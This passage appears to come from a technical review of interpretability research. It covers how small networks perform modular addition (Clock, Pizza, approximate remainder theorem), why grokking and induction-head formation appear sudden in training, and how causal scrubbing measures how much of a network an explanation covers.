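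However, networks with ordinary attention do not always learn the Clock. After several attempts at a width of 1,024, eight times the usual, the team obtained one that was clearly a Pizza, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156. The Clock also does not need attention to do all the multiplying, since the neurons did much of it in Nanda and colleagues' network.

These comparisons also cover only a minority of the networks that learned the task. The team's test for circular embeddings was passed by 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6–12% of those with two to four layers. The other networks' embeddings formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and the team left the study of how those networks add for future work. The test required the four directions in which the embeddings varied most to be almost pure waves, so a network would fail if one of these directions mixed waves of two frequencies.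 Some of the networks that failed may therefore still add with a few frequencies.

### An approximate remainder theorem

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the Clock, the Pizza and the solutions in networks without attention all follow one template, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem breaks a sum modulo a large number into sums modulo its factors.

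Because 91 is 7 times 13, 50 + 51 modulo 91 can be worked out from remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13. Modulo 7, the two numbers are 1 and 2, so the answer leaves a remainder of 3. Modulo 13, they are 11 and 12, so it leaves a remainder of 10. The first remainder narrows the answer to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second narrows it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of equally spaced numbers that share a remainder.

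A prime such as 59 or 113 has no smaller factors to work with. The study therefore defines approximate cosets, whose members are close together on a circle instead of sharing an exact remainder. Suppose d is the step between neighbours on the circle at frequency f. An approximate coset is a run of neighbours around some number c:

c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d

A neuron at one frequency responds to a set of possible answers, and the network finds the right one by combining several frequencies. Modulo 113, for example, neighbours at frequency 14 are 8 apart, so 21, 29, 37, 45 and 53 form an approximate coset around 37. At frequency 35, neighbours are 42 apart and the corresponding set is 66, 108, 37, 79 and 8, which shares only 37 with the first.

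The study proves that a network needs few frequencies for this. Suppose it gives equal weight to m frequencies chosen at random for a modulus n. If

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

then, with probability at least ρ, the right answer's score exceeds every other score by more than δm. For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 3.9. Four random frequencies therefore have at least an even chance of putting the right answer ahead by more than 0.4. For a modulus of 12,769, which is 113 squared, eight are enough. The number grows with the logarithm of the modulus, as does the number of factors in the exact theorem. The bound is cautious. For five frequencies modulo 113 it guarantees a gap of only about 0.87 at the same odds, whereas the five in Nanda and colleagues' network give about 2.4.

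The team tested the template on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, using both constant and ordinary attention. The number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, for both prime and composite moduli. The experiments also showed that some networks in earlier studies had used every frequency because they had only one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings. Adding either trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful, so networks don't need attention to use few frequencies. The team could not explain this reduction.

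In every architecture, the input to most first-layer neurons was close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b with the same frequency. In many of the training settings tested, replacing the neurons with fitted formulas did not lower accuracy. Deeper layers of the transformers also needed waves in a + b.

The most specific support for the remainder theorem account comes from networks trained modulo 66. They favoured frequencies that share a factor with 66 and so produce exact cosets, a preference we would not expect from the use of waves alone. The template explains less for prime moduli. Any neuron that follows a wave is positive on a run of neighbouring numbers, and the definition of an approximate coset doesn't limit the run's length, so finding approximate cosets adds little to finding waves. The study compares its template to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a network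 of connected points, which programmers can implement with different data structures. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza can be different circuits that share a template.

### The same disc in both networks

Much of the same team then made a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the circuits themselves are nearly the same. They looked at the inputs to the MLP neurons, before ReLU, and studied all the neurons at one frequency together. If each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b, it can be written as

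cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are the neuron's phases, which set where the two waves peak. When the phases are equal, this expands to

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

Every neuron in the group then receives a mixture of the same two quantities, the coordinates of the sum of the two points, which is twice the Pizza's midpoint. These coordinates fill a disc when plotted for all pairs of inputs. When the phases are unrelated, the neurons receive mixtures of four quantities, the sine and cosine of each input number. These form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

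The team downloaded the Clock and Pizza models that Zhong and colleagues had published and applied this analysis to one frequency in each. In both, two principal components (the directions in which the data vary most) explained more than 99% of the variance, and both plots showed the same disc. An MLP that receives the sum of the two embeddings also produced a disc, but one that receives them side by side produced a torus, with four components that each explained about 25% of the variance.

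To see whether this was typical, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of the four types and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. If a neuron has equal phases for its two inputs, this pair lies on the line a = b. Neurons clustered near that line in every type except the MLP with separate embeddings, and their distributions were very similar for constant and ordinary attention. They also counted the holes in the shapes formed at each layer, which distinguishes a disc from a circle or a torus. In networks with up to three layers, the shapes in both kinds of transformer generally started as a disc and ended near a circle.

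In the Clock as Zhong and colleagues described it, attention produces cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) before the MLP layer, so the neurons' inputs would lie on a circle instead of filling a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that inputs of the form above cannot lie on a circle, and conclude that the pure Clock does not arise naturally in practice.

Their own data are still compatible with a real difference, though. When they recalculated the two older measures over all combinations of inputs and answers, neither always separated the two kinds of attention, but gradient symmetry still did so fairly well. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, constant and ordinary attention differed by 0.78 in gradient symmetry and 0.21 in distance irrelevance. The paper's table labels the 0.78 a very strong difference, although the text describes the two kinds of network as very close on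 every measure.

The disc also cannot fully explain how the ordinary transformer works. If the transformer's neurons received only the midpoint, it should be less accurate on nearly opposite inputs, as the Pizza is. Yet Zhong and colleagues found that the transformer's accuracy on a single circle did not depend on a − b. The small part of the input outside the disc might account for this. Even a part with 1% of the variance is about a tenth of the signal's typical size, whereas the disc's contribution falls below 3% of its maximum for the most nearly opposite pairs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that, with ordinary attention, a few neurons' inputs also contain a wave in a + b. They describe attention as a weak source of multiplication, but a weak source could matter a great deal for the pairs on which the Pizza does worst.

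### Before and after ReLU

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues contrast their formula for neurons with the one in Nanda and colleagues' paper. Their formula is first-order, because it only adds one wave in a to one wave in b. Nanda and colleagues' formula is second-order, because it also includes products such as cos(wa) cos(wb). The two formulas mostly do not conflict, because Nanda and colleagues fitted the outputs of the ReLU, while the later studies fitted its inputs. The approximation in Nanda's write-up showed that ReLU can turn a sum of two waves into an output that contains their product.

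A smaller conflict remains because two of the heads in Nanda and colleagues' network already form products before the MLP layer, so the inputs to neurons at those heads' frequencies should include second-order terms. For the head at frequency 52, α is about 0.29. If the head simply copies cosines, the product has a coefficient of about 0.58, compared with 0.5 for each plain wave. The products are a substantial part of that head's output, although two other heads add more plain waves at the same frequency. The Clock model with the clean disc was a different network trained on a different modulus, so it does not show how large these terms are in Nanda and colleagues' network.

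### Why a good fit is not enough

Researchers often support an account of how a network works by reporting how much of the variance in its logits a formula explains. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) show that this measure alone cannot distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. They generated artificial logits from each formula and fitted the other formula to them. The wrong formula explained 81% of the variance in both cases.

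This figure follows from the Pizza formula's extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Averaged over all pairs, the factor is about 2/π, or 0.64, and its square is ½. The best multiple of the Clock formula therefore explains (2/π)² ÷ ½, or about 0.81, of the variance in pure Pizza logits. The best multiple of the Pizza formula explains the same share of the variance in pure Clock logits.

The figure helps interpret the results on modulo 113. The Clock formula explained 95% of the variance in Nanda and colleagues' main network, more than it could explain in a pure Pizza. Some of their other networks are harder to classify because the formula explained less than 81%, including the network trained on 80% of the sums and at least one trained with dropout. These networks use a few frequencies, but the fits do not show that they use the Clock.

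Sager and colleagues wanted to know whether different training methods produce different algorithms, so they ran two further tests on their own networks, which add modulo 31. In the first, they fitted the Clock formula and then added the Pizza formula. The addition raised the explained variance by 0.19 on artificial Pizza data, but by at most 0.0012 on the trained networks, about as much as on pure noise. The second test measured distance irrelevance, which was between 0.976 and 0.990 in the networks they examined most closely, even higher than in Zhong and colleagues' Clock model.

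These networks are therefore not Pizzas, but the result is only weak evidence about transformers, because the networks are MLPs that receive the two numbers side by side. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus in networks with this arrangement, and Zhong and colleagues had also found very high distance irrelevance in them. The Clock formula only partly describes the networks tested here. With standard training, it explained only 57% of the variance in the logits, though the fitted formula alone gave the right answer for every sum held out of training.

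### What the networks share

Networks other than transformers and MLPs can also add using a few frequencies. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained a recurrent network to add modulo 113. This network reads its input one token at a time and has no attention. It used six frequencies, and its final state contained waves in a + b at each of them, with an error of less than 2%. Removing any one frequency left its accuracy at 99.4% or higher, but removing four lowered it to 28.3%.

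In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) found matching circles in the embeddings and output weights of an MLP trained modulo 97, and described the solution as essentially a single circle. The study of approximate cosets, however, found that single-frequency solutions are rare, and attributed this to the small gap they leave between right and wrong answers.

Networks that use the same formula can still differ greatly in how they spread the computation across neurons. With standard training, Sager and colleagues' networks relied on the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in their first layer. This rose to about 254 when the team adjusted training so that every neuron in the layer received a learning signal of the same size. The tests for the Clock and the Pizza gave the same result for both versions. When the team repeatedly deleted the neuron whose removal did the most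 damage, accuracy fell below half after 23 deletions in the standard network and 61 in the adjusted one.

The evidence for a common method is therefore strongest at a fairly abstract level. Most of the networks that researchers have closely analysed represent numbers as waves at a few frequencies and favour the answer on which those frequencies agree. The two kinds of transformer also have similar inputs to the MLP layer, where the disc accounts for nearly all the variation. They differ in how strongly the final logits depend on the distance between the two inputs, and in how much multiplication attention does before the MLP layer. It is reasonable to call them one algorithm when explaining why a network needs only a few frequencies, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing whether it is closer to the Clock or the Pizza.

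## Why do both circuits appear suddenly during training?

Both circuits form gradually, but the usual measures of performance show little of this progress. In the modular-addition network, memorised answers outweigh the circuit's output on unseen sums until late in training. Each part of an induction head hardly lowers the loss until the other parts work too, so all the parts improve very slowly at first and then quickly together.

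### Two measures of hidden progress

Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what was changing in their addition network during the thousands of epochs (passes through the training set) before it generalised. They looked for progress measures, which are quantities that change fairly smoothly before a sudden improvement and help to bring it about. They then used the five key frequencies of the finished network to calculate two versions of the loss at earlier stages of training.

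- Restricted loss keeps only the key-frequency waves in a + b (and a constant) in the logits. It measures how well the network would do if it used the circuit alone.
- Excluded loss removes the key frequencies, keeps everything else, and uses only the training sums. It measures how well the network would do without the circuit. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing a few should hardly affect them.

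The two measures divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During memorisation, removing the key frequencies makes little difference because the network does not use them yet. During circuit formation, the training loss stays flat but the excluded loss (the training loss with those frequencies removed) rises, so the network increasingly relies on the circuit even for sums it had already memorised. When only the key frequencies are kept, accuracy rises earlier than in the full network, which shows that the circuit can add before the network as a whole can.

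The full network lags behind because its logits combine what the circuit computes with what the network has memorised. Both favour the right answer on a training sum, but the memorised part may favour any answer on an unseen one. Suppose that, on an unseen sum, the circuit favours the right answer over a particular wrong one by 5 logits, while the memorised part favours the wrong one by 8. The network then gets the sum wrong by 3. If the circuit's lead grows to 7 and the memorised part's shrinks to 6, the network gets it right by 1. The answer has flipped even though both parts changed gradually. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy jumps if the answers to many unseen sums flip at about the same time.

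Nanda's team trained four other networks with the same design, and these went through the same phases. All of them finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied between networks.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, found hidden progress in a simpler network with one hidden layer, which they trained 20 times to add modulo 31. In every run, the training loss varied by less than 8% between updates 4,500 and 12,000, a window chosen in advance, while accuracy on unseen sums rose from zero to above 90%. They also fitted a separate output layer to the neurons' activations, using only the training sums. This layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen sums more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did, so the neurons held the necessary information well before the network made good use of it. However,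 their training method takes steps of a fixed length however small the gradient is, which keeps the weights moving on a plateau. Standard training might not change the neurons as much while the loss is flat.

Nanda and colleagues' measures explain the jump after it happens but do not predict it. Each network has its own key frequencies, which the team read off the finished weights. To avoid needing the finished weights, they also calculated the excluded loss separately for all 56 frequencies and took the highest value. The curves looked similar, but this method still requires knowing that the network adds with waves. The team also had no theory of how far a measure must move before the jump happens.

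### What weight decay does

Once the network gets all its training sums right, larger logits still reduce the loss, but they usually require larger weights, and weight decay shrinks the weights. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the circuit replaces memorisation because it reaches the same training loss with smaller weights. Memorising takes more capacity with every extra training sum, whereas the circuit needs the same capacity for any number of sums. The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and steeply during cleanup, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

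It also fits the results of varying the amount of training data. With 30–50% of all sums in the training set, the networks memorised first and generalised later. With 60% or more they generalised straight away, and with 10% or 20% they had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. For modulo 401, which has many more sums, 20% was enough for a network to generalise without delay.

Without weight decay, the standard network never generalised and its excluded loss never rose, so it does not seem to have formed the circuit. Dropout could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not. The team guessed that this penalty concentrates the computation in a few neurons, while the circuit needs many.

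Stronger weight decay shortened the delay. Generalisation took about 20,000 epochs with a weight decay of 0.3, 5,000–10,000 with 1, and 3,000 with 3. The paper's text appears to swap the first and last figures, judging by its own description of the trend. Multiplying each number of epochs by the weight decay gives 6,000, 5,000–10,000 and 9,000, so the delay is roughly inversely proportional to the weight decay.

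Pracher and colleagues derived this relationship for a simpler kind of network trained with squared error. Weight decay stops the outputs from quite reaching their targets, even when every training answer is right. In a network with one hidden layer, the fraction of a target pattern that remains as error is

2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

where λ is the weight decay (suitably scaled) and Λ measures how easily small changes in the weights can move the outputs along that pattern. If Λ is 18 times λ, 10% of the pattern is missing. If Λ is only twice λ, half of it is missing. The patterns that the network represents worst therefore keep the largest share of their error, and this error continues to drive learning. For modular addition, the relevant patterns are waves. As the network gets better at representing a wave, Λ grows and the error shrinks.

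In this theory, the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay. Pracher's team confirmed this on an 84 by 90 grid of the two settings, and found the same scaling in a small transformer that doesn't meet the theory's assumptions. If the weight decay is too strong, the waves never grow large enough for the network to generalise, and if it is stronger still, the network cannot even fit its training sums. The timing alone is not good evidence for the mechanism because, as the team acknowledges, linear models that learn no new features can show the same relationship.

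### How each neuron settles on a frequency

A neuron starts with random weights that contain a little of every frequency, and training usually leaves it with only one frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* explains this as a competition between frequencies within each neuron. The theory covers a network with one hidden layer, small starting weights and neurons that square their input instead of applying ReLU.

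Consider one frequency in one neuron. The input weights for the numbers a and b form waves of size α and phase φ, so the neuron receives

α cos(wa + φ) + α cos(wb + φ)

Squaring this produces several terms, including α² cos(w(a + b) + 2φ). The output weight for each candidate answer c is another wave, β cos(wc + ψ). Multiplying the two gives a contribution to the logit of

½ α²β cos(w(a + b − c) + 2φ − ψ)

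plus terms that do not help to find the sum. When ψ equals 2φ, this contribution is greatest at the right answer. When the two differ by half a turn, it is lowest there. The mismatch 2φ − ψ therefore determines whether training strengthens the wave. The theory shows that the waves grow in proportion to the cosine of the mismatch, while their phases turn so as to reduce it. In the trained networks, the output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase in every neuron.

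The frequency that starts with large waves and a small mismatch comes to dominate. A small head start is enough, because growth speeds up as the waves get larger. Suppose two frequencies are perfectly aligned, with equal input and output waves, so that each grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size. If one starts at 1 and the other at 1.2, then by the time the larger reaches 24, it is five times the size of the smaller, which has reached only 4.8.

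The study then trained a ReLU network on 75% of the sums modulo 23, with weight decay, and described three stages. In the first, the network fits its training sums while every frequency in a neuron grows at its own rate. It first learns sums whose mirror image is also in the training set, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, and temporarily gets the other training sums wrong. In the second stage, the winning frequency keeps growing while weight decay prunes the rest, and the test loss drops sharply. In the third stage, from about step 10,000, weight decay dominates and test accuracy slowly climbs to 100%. The total size of the weights was still growing in the second stage, so generalisation can begin before it falls. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, by contrast, the weights were already shrinking as the circuit formed.

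Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that this theory assumes the waves, because it describes the weights in terms of frequencies from the start. They derive the waves from the training data instead. Adding a fixed a moves every value of b the same number of places around the circle, so the table linking each b to its answer is a shift. There is one such table for each a, and these tables appear in the equations for the first steps of training. Sines and cosines are the patterns that every shift changes only in phase, so each frequency evolves almost independently of the others.

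Wang's team also explains how weight decay removes small waves. It shrinks each wave in proportion to the wave's size, while training enlarges it roughly in proportion to the square of its size, so waves that start below a certain size die out. In the team's experiments, most neurons shrank almost to nothing, and the few that grew each had one dominant frequency.

The experiments also used training data in which 10% of the sums had random wrong answers. With no weight decay, the network learned all its training answers, right and wrong, and scored zero on unseen sums. With a weight decay of 0.0001, it learned the same answers but also generalised. At 0.0005 it generalised and forgot the wrong answers, and at 0.001 it failed to learn.

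Both theories describe the start of training better than the late jump, because they assume small weights. They also do not explain why transformers use so few frequencies. If neurons develop independently, a wide network should use every frequency, as the 512-neuron network for modulo 23 did.

### Can a network grok without weight decay?

Power and colleagues' most extreme example of grokking had no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues suggested that such runs might rely on temporary instabilities in training that have an effect similar to that of weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) argues that grokking doesn't require regularisation, and that networks without it often fail to grok because of rounding errors.

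Once a network gets every training sum right, it can lower the loss by scaling up all its logits, which changes none of its answers. Prieto's team found that training then moves the weights largely in this direction, which delays generalisation and can eventually stop it. At the commonly used 32-bit precision, adding anything smaller than about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 leaves 1 unchanged, so when the right answer's logit is about 16 above all the others, the computed softmax gives it a probability of exactly 1. The loss is then zero, and the training signal for the right answer disappears.

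To test this, the team trained a network with two hidden layers on 40% of the sums modulo 113, without regularisation. With the usual softmax, its accuracy on unseen sums stayed at chance. The team then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 when x is at least 0, and 1/(1 − x) when x is negative

The network now grokked even though its weights grew substantially, so grokking does not require shrinking weights. In a further experiment, the team removed the part of each update that only scales up the logits, and the network generalised without a long delay. Calculating the softmax at higher precision also helped when the training set was large enough, but it only postponed the problem.

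On this account, weight decay helps by limiting the growth of the logits before rounding errors stop learning. This would explain why networks with an ordinary softmax seemed to need it. Prieto and colleagues also note that earlier studies had found grokking without regularisation in shallow networks trained with squared error, which does not use a softmax.

The length of the delay depends on other choices too. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) kept the data, architecture and regularisation the same and multiplied the starting weights by different factors. As the factor increased, networks shifted smoothly from steady learning to grokking. Prieto's team removed the delay by representing each number as a random string of 14 bits instead of a separate symbol, which made the sums harder to memorise. Weight decay is therefore an effective way to get past memorisation, but it isn't the only way and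 doesn't fully explain the delay.

### Why an induction head takes so long to start

An induction head can form without a memorised solution hiding its development, so its sudden appearance needs a different explanation. Nanda and colleagues discuss the problem using random tokens with one repeated passage. In such a text, the previous token gives no information about the next one, so a previous-token head is useless without a second head that looks for its output, and the second head is useless until that output exists. If training only strengthens what already lowers the loss, it is not obvious how either head could begin to form.

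One proposed explanation is that the random starting weights already contain a weak version of the induction circuit. An untrained head spreads its attention over all earlier tokens, so a little of the information it moves comes from the previous token. A later head can use this information to improve the model's predictions slightly, so training strengthens both heads.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the result with a toy model in which three parts are multiplied together. In its simplest form, the parts are single numbers x, y and z, whose product should be 1. The loss is ½(1 − xyz)², and training pushes x upwards at the rate

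yz(1 − xyz)

How fast each number grows depends on the other two. If all three start at 0.01, each initially grows at a rate of only about 0.0001. They take about 90 units of time to grow from 0.01 to 0.1, while the loss falls by just 0.2%. They then take fewer than 10 more units to reach 0.9. If y and z are 1 from the start, x reaches 0.9 in about 2.3 units, and the loss falls without a plateau.

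### Fixing parts of the circuit during training

Singh and colleagues looked for the corresponding parts in a two-layer transformer they had trained to label an image using two labeled examples in the prompt. With five possible labels, random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The network soon learned to choose between the two labels in the prompt, which gave it 50% accuracy. Its accuracy stayed there for a long time, then rose to 99.99% as the induction heads formed.

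To find out what was delaying the circuit, the team used a method they call clamping. From the first step of training, they overwrote the activations of some parts of the circuit with the values that a working circuit would produce, and left the network to learn the rest. For simplicity, they used a network with a single head in the second layer.

| Parts supplied from the start | What happened to the loss |
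|---|---|
| None | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| Attention to the previous token and copying it forward | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| Copying the previous token forward, and copying the label to the output | Nearly smooth fall |
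| Everything except copying the label to the output | Smooth fall |

The plateau almost disappeared only when the network had one part left to learn. The team concluded that three parts slow one another's learning: the previous-token head, the matching of queries with keys, and the copying of the label to the output. Researchers had mostly focused on the first two and assumed that copying was easy.

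The same method showed why some data make the circuit form later. Increasing the number of different images slowed matching but not copying, while increasing the number of labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the drop in the full network's loss, so the loss curve alone could not have distinguished the two effects.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between the heads and the loss, because the experiment changed the course of training. However, the network was small and the task was artificial, and with ordinary text some parts of the circuit might lower the loss on their own. For instance, a previous-token head could help predict common phrases before any induction head exists.

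### The order in which the parts form

Bietti and colleagues found in 2023 that the circuit forms from the output backwards. They trained a simplified two-layer transformer on newly generated sequences at every step. In some runs, they froze parts of it for the first 300 steps. The attention parts learned nothing while the output weights were frozen, but the output weights could learn on their own. Matching in the second layer was also easier to learn before the previous-token head than after it. The team proved that, in an idealised setting, three training steps in this order are enough to produce the circuit.

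Muşat and colleagues worked out how long each part takes. Training can change their network in 19 ways, but they let only the three that form the induction head vary, starting from zero. They considered a list of N item-label pairs.

1. The output part forms first. Untrained attention returns an average of everything in the text, which includes the right label, so it helps slightly to output this average. The right label makes up only about 1/N of it, so this part takes a time proportional to N.
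2. Matching comes next. Untrained attention in the first layer gives each label a faint trace of the item before it. The sixth token, for example, puts a sixth of its attention on the fifth. The second layer can use these traces to find the right label, but they are also weaker in a longer text. The two effects multiply, so this part takes a time proportional to N².
3. The previous-token head forms last. The other two parts can now use a stronger trace at once, so it develops quickly.

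The total time is therefore proportional to N², so doubling the number of pairs makes the circuit take about four times as long to form. The team's experiments matched this. The proof assumes that the items, labels and positions do not overlap in the network's vectors, and that the question is always about the last pair. The time may not scale exactly as N² for ordinary text, where a repeated word often comes soon after its first use.

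This order also fits the plateau that Singh and colleagues saw. If the prompt contains two labels, a network that can output labels from the prompt but cannot yet find the right one would be correct half the time.

The previous-token head may also develop unevenly along the text. In Bietti and colleagues' experiments, it learned early positions much faster than late ones. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) traces this to how the model encodes positions. If every position has its own vector, the network must learn each link between neighbouring positions separately, and the strength of the learned link at position t falls roughly as 1/t. If the encoding depends only on the distance between tokens, the network learns one link that works at every position.

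### Fresh text and repeated examples

The frequencies in a neuron and the parts of an induction head grow in much the same way. In both cases, the gradient on one set of weights depends on the product of others, so growth starts slowly and speeds up. The circuits differ in how much useful computation they do before the jump. The addition circuit already works during the plateau, and removing the frequencies it doesn't use from the logits reveals it. A half-formed induction head does much less. In the toy model, when all three parts have reached a tenth of their final strength, their product is only a thousandth of its final value.

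The two kinds of model also train on different data. The addition network sees the same few thousand sums in every epoch, so it can memorise them, and its accuracy on training sums diverges from its accuracy on unseen ones. Language models mostly read new text, so there is little to memorise, and the sudden change early in their training appears in the training loss itself. Weight decay has no special role in that change, since Muşat and colleagues' equations leave it out and still produce the plateau and the drop.

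Nanda and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of training data by training a two-layer attention-only transformer to continue repeated passages in random text. When every example was new, training and test loss dropped suddenly and together as induction heads formed. When trained on just 512 examples, the same model memorised them first and generalised much later. Grokking can therefore occur with induction heads too, if the training set is small enough to memorise.

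## How much of each network does its explanation cover?

In one small transformer, the standard account of induction heads explains only about a third of the benefit the heads provide. The account of modular addition covers more of its network, although it did not at first explain how the MLP layer works. How complete either account looks depends on the standard used to judge it.

- Fit: a formula taken from the explanation reproduces the network's activations or outputs.
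- Intervention: the network keeps working when researchers replace everything that the explanation treats as irrelevant.
- Guarantee: the explanation makes it possible to prove a minimum accuracy over all inputs without trying them all.

Fitting a network's logits is the easiest standard for an explanation to meet, and a wrong formula can nearly meet it. For example, the Clock and Pizza formulas each explain 81% of the variance in logits generated by the other.

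### Testing an explanation by swapping activations

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a general test of the second kind. In an ordinary ablation, researchers choose which component to remove and what to replace it with. Causal scrubbing derives the replacements from the explanation and makes them all at once.

Researchers first write the explanation as a diagram of simple steps and match each step to a part of the network. Suppose a network takes three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is above 3. The proposed explanation is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results. The third number and a fourth part, C, should not matter. If the explanation is right, two kinds of swap should not hurt the network's performance.

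1. A part can take its activation from another input that gives the same result at that step. In both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) the first number is above 3, so A's activation on one input can replace its activation on the other.
2. Anything irrelevant can come from any input at all. This applies to C, to the third number, and to the second number where it feeds into A.

The algorithm works backwards from the output, makes every swap that the explanation allows, and picks the replacement inputs at random. The loss should hardly change if the explanation is right, but it usually rises if the explanation leaves out important information, because the swaps destroy that information. Since the replacements come from real inputs, each part still produces its usual range of activations, but these carry only the information about the current input that the explanation includes.

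### Induction heads under the test

The Redwood team applied the method to the two-layer transformer described earlier, where feeding the two likely induction heads a random other text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The heads were therefore worth 0.053 on the selected examples. The team scored each explanation by how much of this difference remained after the swaps:

score = (0.213 − loss after the swaps) / 0.053

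An explanation scores 0% if the induction heads become useless and 100% if the model does as well as before.

In the standard account, the induction heads' values and queries come straight from the token embeddings, and their keys come only from the previous-token head. The team tested each of these three claims by keeping the specified input and taking everything else in the first layer from the other text. The test of the previous-token head was strict. The head could pass on only the token one place back, and its attention weights also came from the other text.

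Tested separately, the claim about values scored 90%, the one about keys 79% and the one about queries 51%. Together they scored 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The team described the experiment to some of the researchers behind the induction-heads paper, who guessed the results roughly correctly.

The team then added paths that the standard account leaves out.

| What the induction heads may use from the first layer | Values | Keys | Queries | All together |
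|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 90% | 79% | 51% | 35% |
| All heads, with typical attention patterns | 97% | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| The same, with keys and queries covering the last three tokens | 97% | 91% | 87% | 76% |
| The same, with four heads running normally for keys and queries | 97% | 97% | 98% | 91% |
| Three of those heads limited to the current token for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
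| The same, with two kinds of position for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The largest gain, which raised the score to 62%, came from accounting for the other first-layer heads. Many of them put some attention on the current token, which adds a transformed copy of it to the residual stream. An induction head can learn to read both this copy and the original embedding. The team allowed for this but still took the first-layer attention weights from the other text, so the induction heads could use what the earlier heads typically write, but not how their attention responds to a particular passage.

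Allowing keys and queries to depend on the current token and the two before it raised the score to 76%, as we would expect if these heads match more than one token.

The next problem came from the test as much as from the explanation. Three first-layer heads often attend to every copy of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for example, one of them attended to every earlier "Democratic" as well. All the copies have the same embedding, so the head's output is the same as if it had attended only to the current token. But the test used attention weights from another text, where the copies are in different places, so the head read unrelated words. When the team let these three heads and the previous-token head run normally, the score rose to 91%.

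That version leaves most of what the four heads do unspecified, so the team tested a more specific one. They split the output of each of the three heads into two parts: what the head would write if it attended only to the current token, and the remainder. For the queries, they kept the first part and took the remainder from the other text. They also restored the earlier restrictions on the previous-token head. The overall score fell to 86%, but the score for queries fell only from 98% to 97%. The three heads therefore contribute to the queries almost entirely by rewriting the current token.

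Most of the remaining loss was in the keys, because the previous-token head does not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", the head skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". The team used a short list of quotation marks and common words to sort positions into typical and atypical, then swapped attention weights only within each group. This raised the score to 89%, even though the team considered the rule clearly too simple.

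In every row of the table, the combined score is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the standard account, the product is 0.90 × 0.79 × 0.51, or 36%. The errors seem to compound, so an explanation can be poor overall even when each of its three claims looks tolerable.

The missing paths are consistent with the same algorithm, in which the heads find an earlier match and copy what followed it. But the heads identify the match from several tokens and several earlier heads. The standard account's main weakness is that it describes the query too simply.

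### Why a vaguer explanation scores higher

An explanation that treats more of the network as relevant allows fewer swaps, so it has fewer chances to fail. Someone could declare every connection relevant, make no swaps and score 100% without explaining anything. The explanation that scored 86% allows more swaps than the one that scored 91%, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation.

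The same thing happened with a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Redwood Research tested one claim about which heads matter, together with more detailed claims about how those heads get their information. The score was 88% with one detailed claim added, 84% with another, and 72% with both.

The percentages are also hard to interpret on their own. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix notes that they can be negative or exceed 100%, so they are not true fractions of a mechanism. A few months after publication, one author wrote that they had been wrong to think they understood the numbers. They would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct, but they could not tell whether one with a much lower score was mostly right or nearly useless. Another commenter worried that the test might be too strict a standard for calling something a circuit.

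A false explanation can even improve the score. The appendix describes a program that must either guess the last bit of a scrambled number or answer "I don't know". In easy rounds, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The program cannot unscramble numbers, so it does best by guessing in easy rounds and answering "I don't know" in hard ones. If the two kinds of round are equally common, it averages 0.25 points per round.

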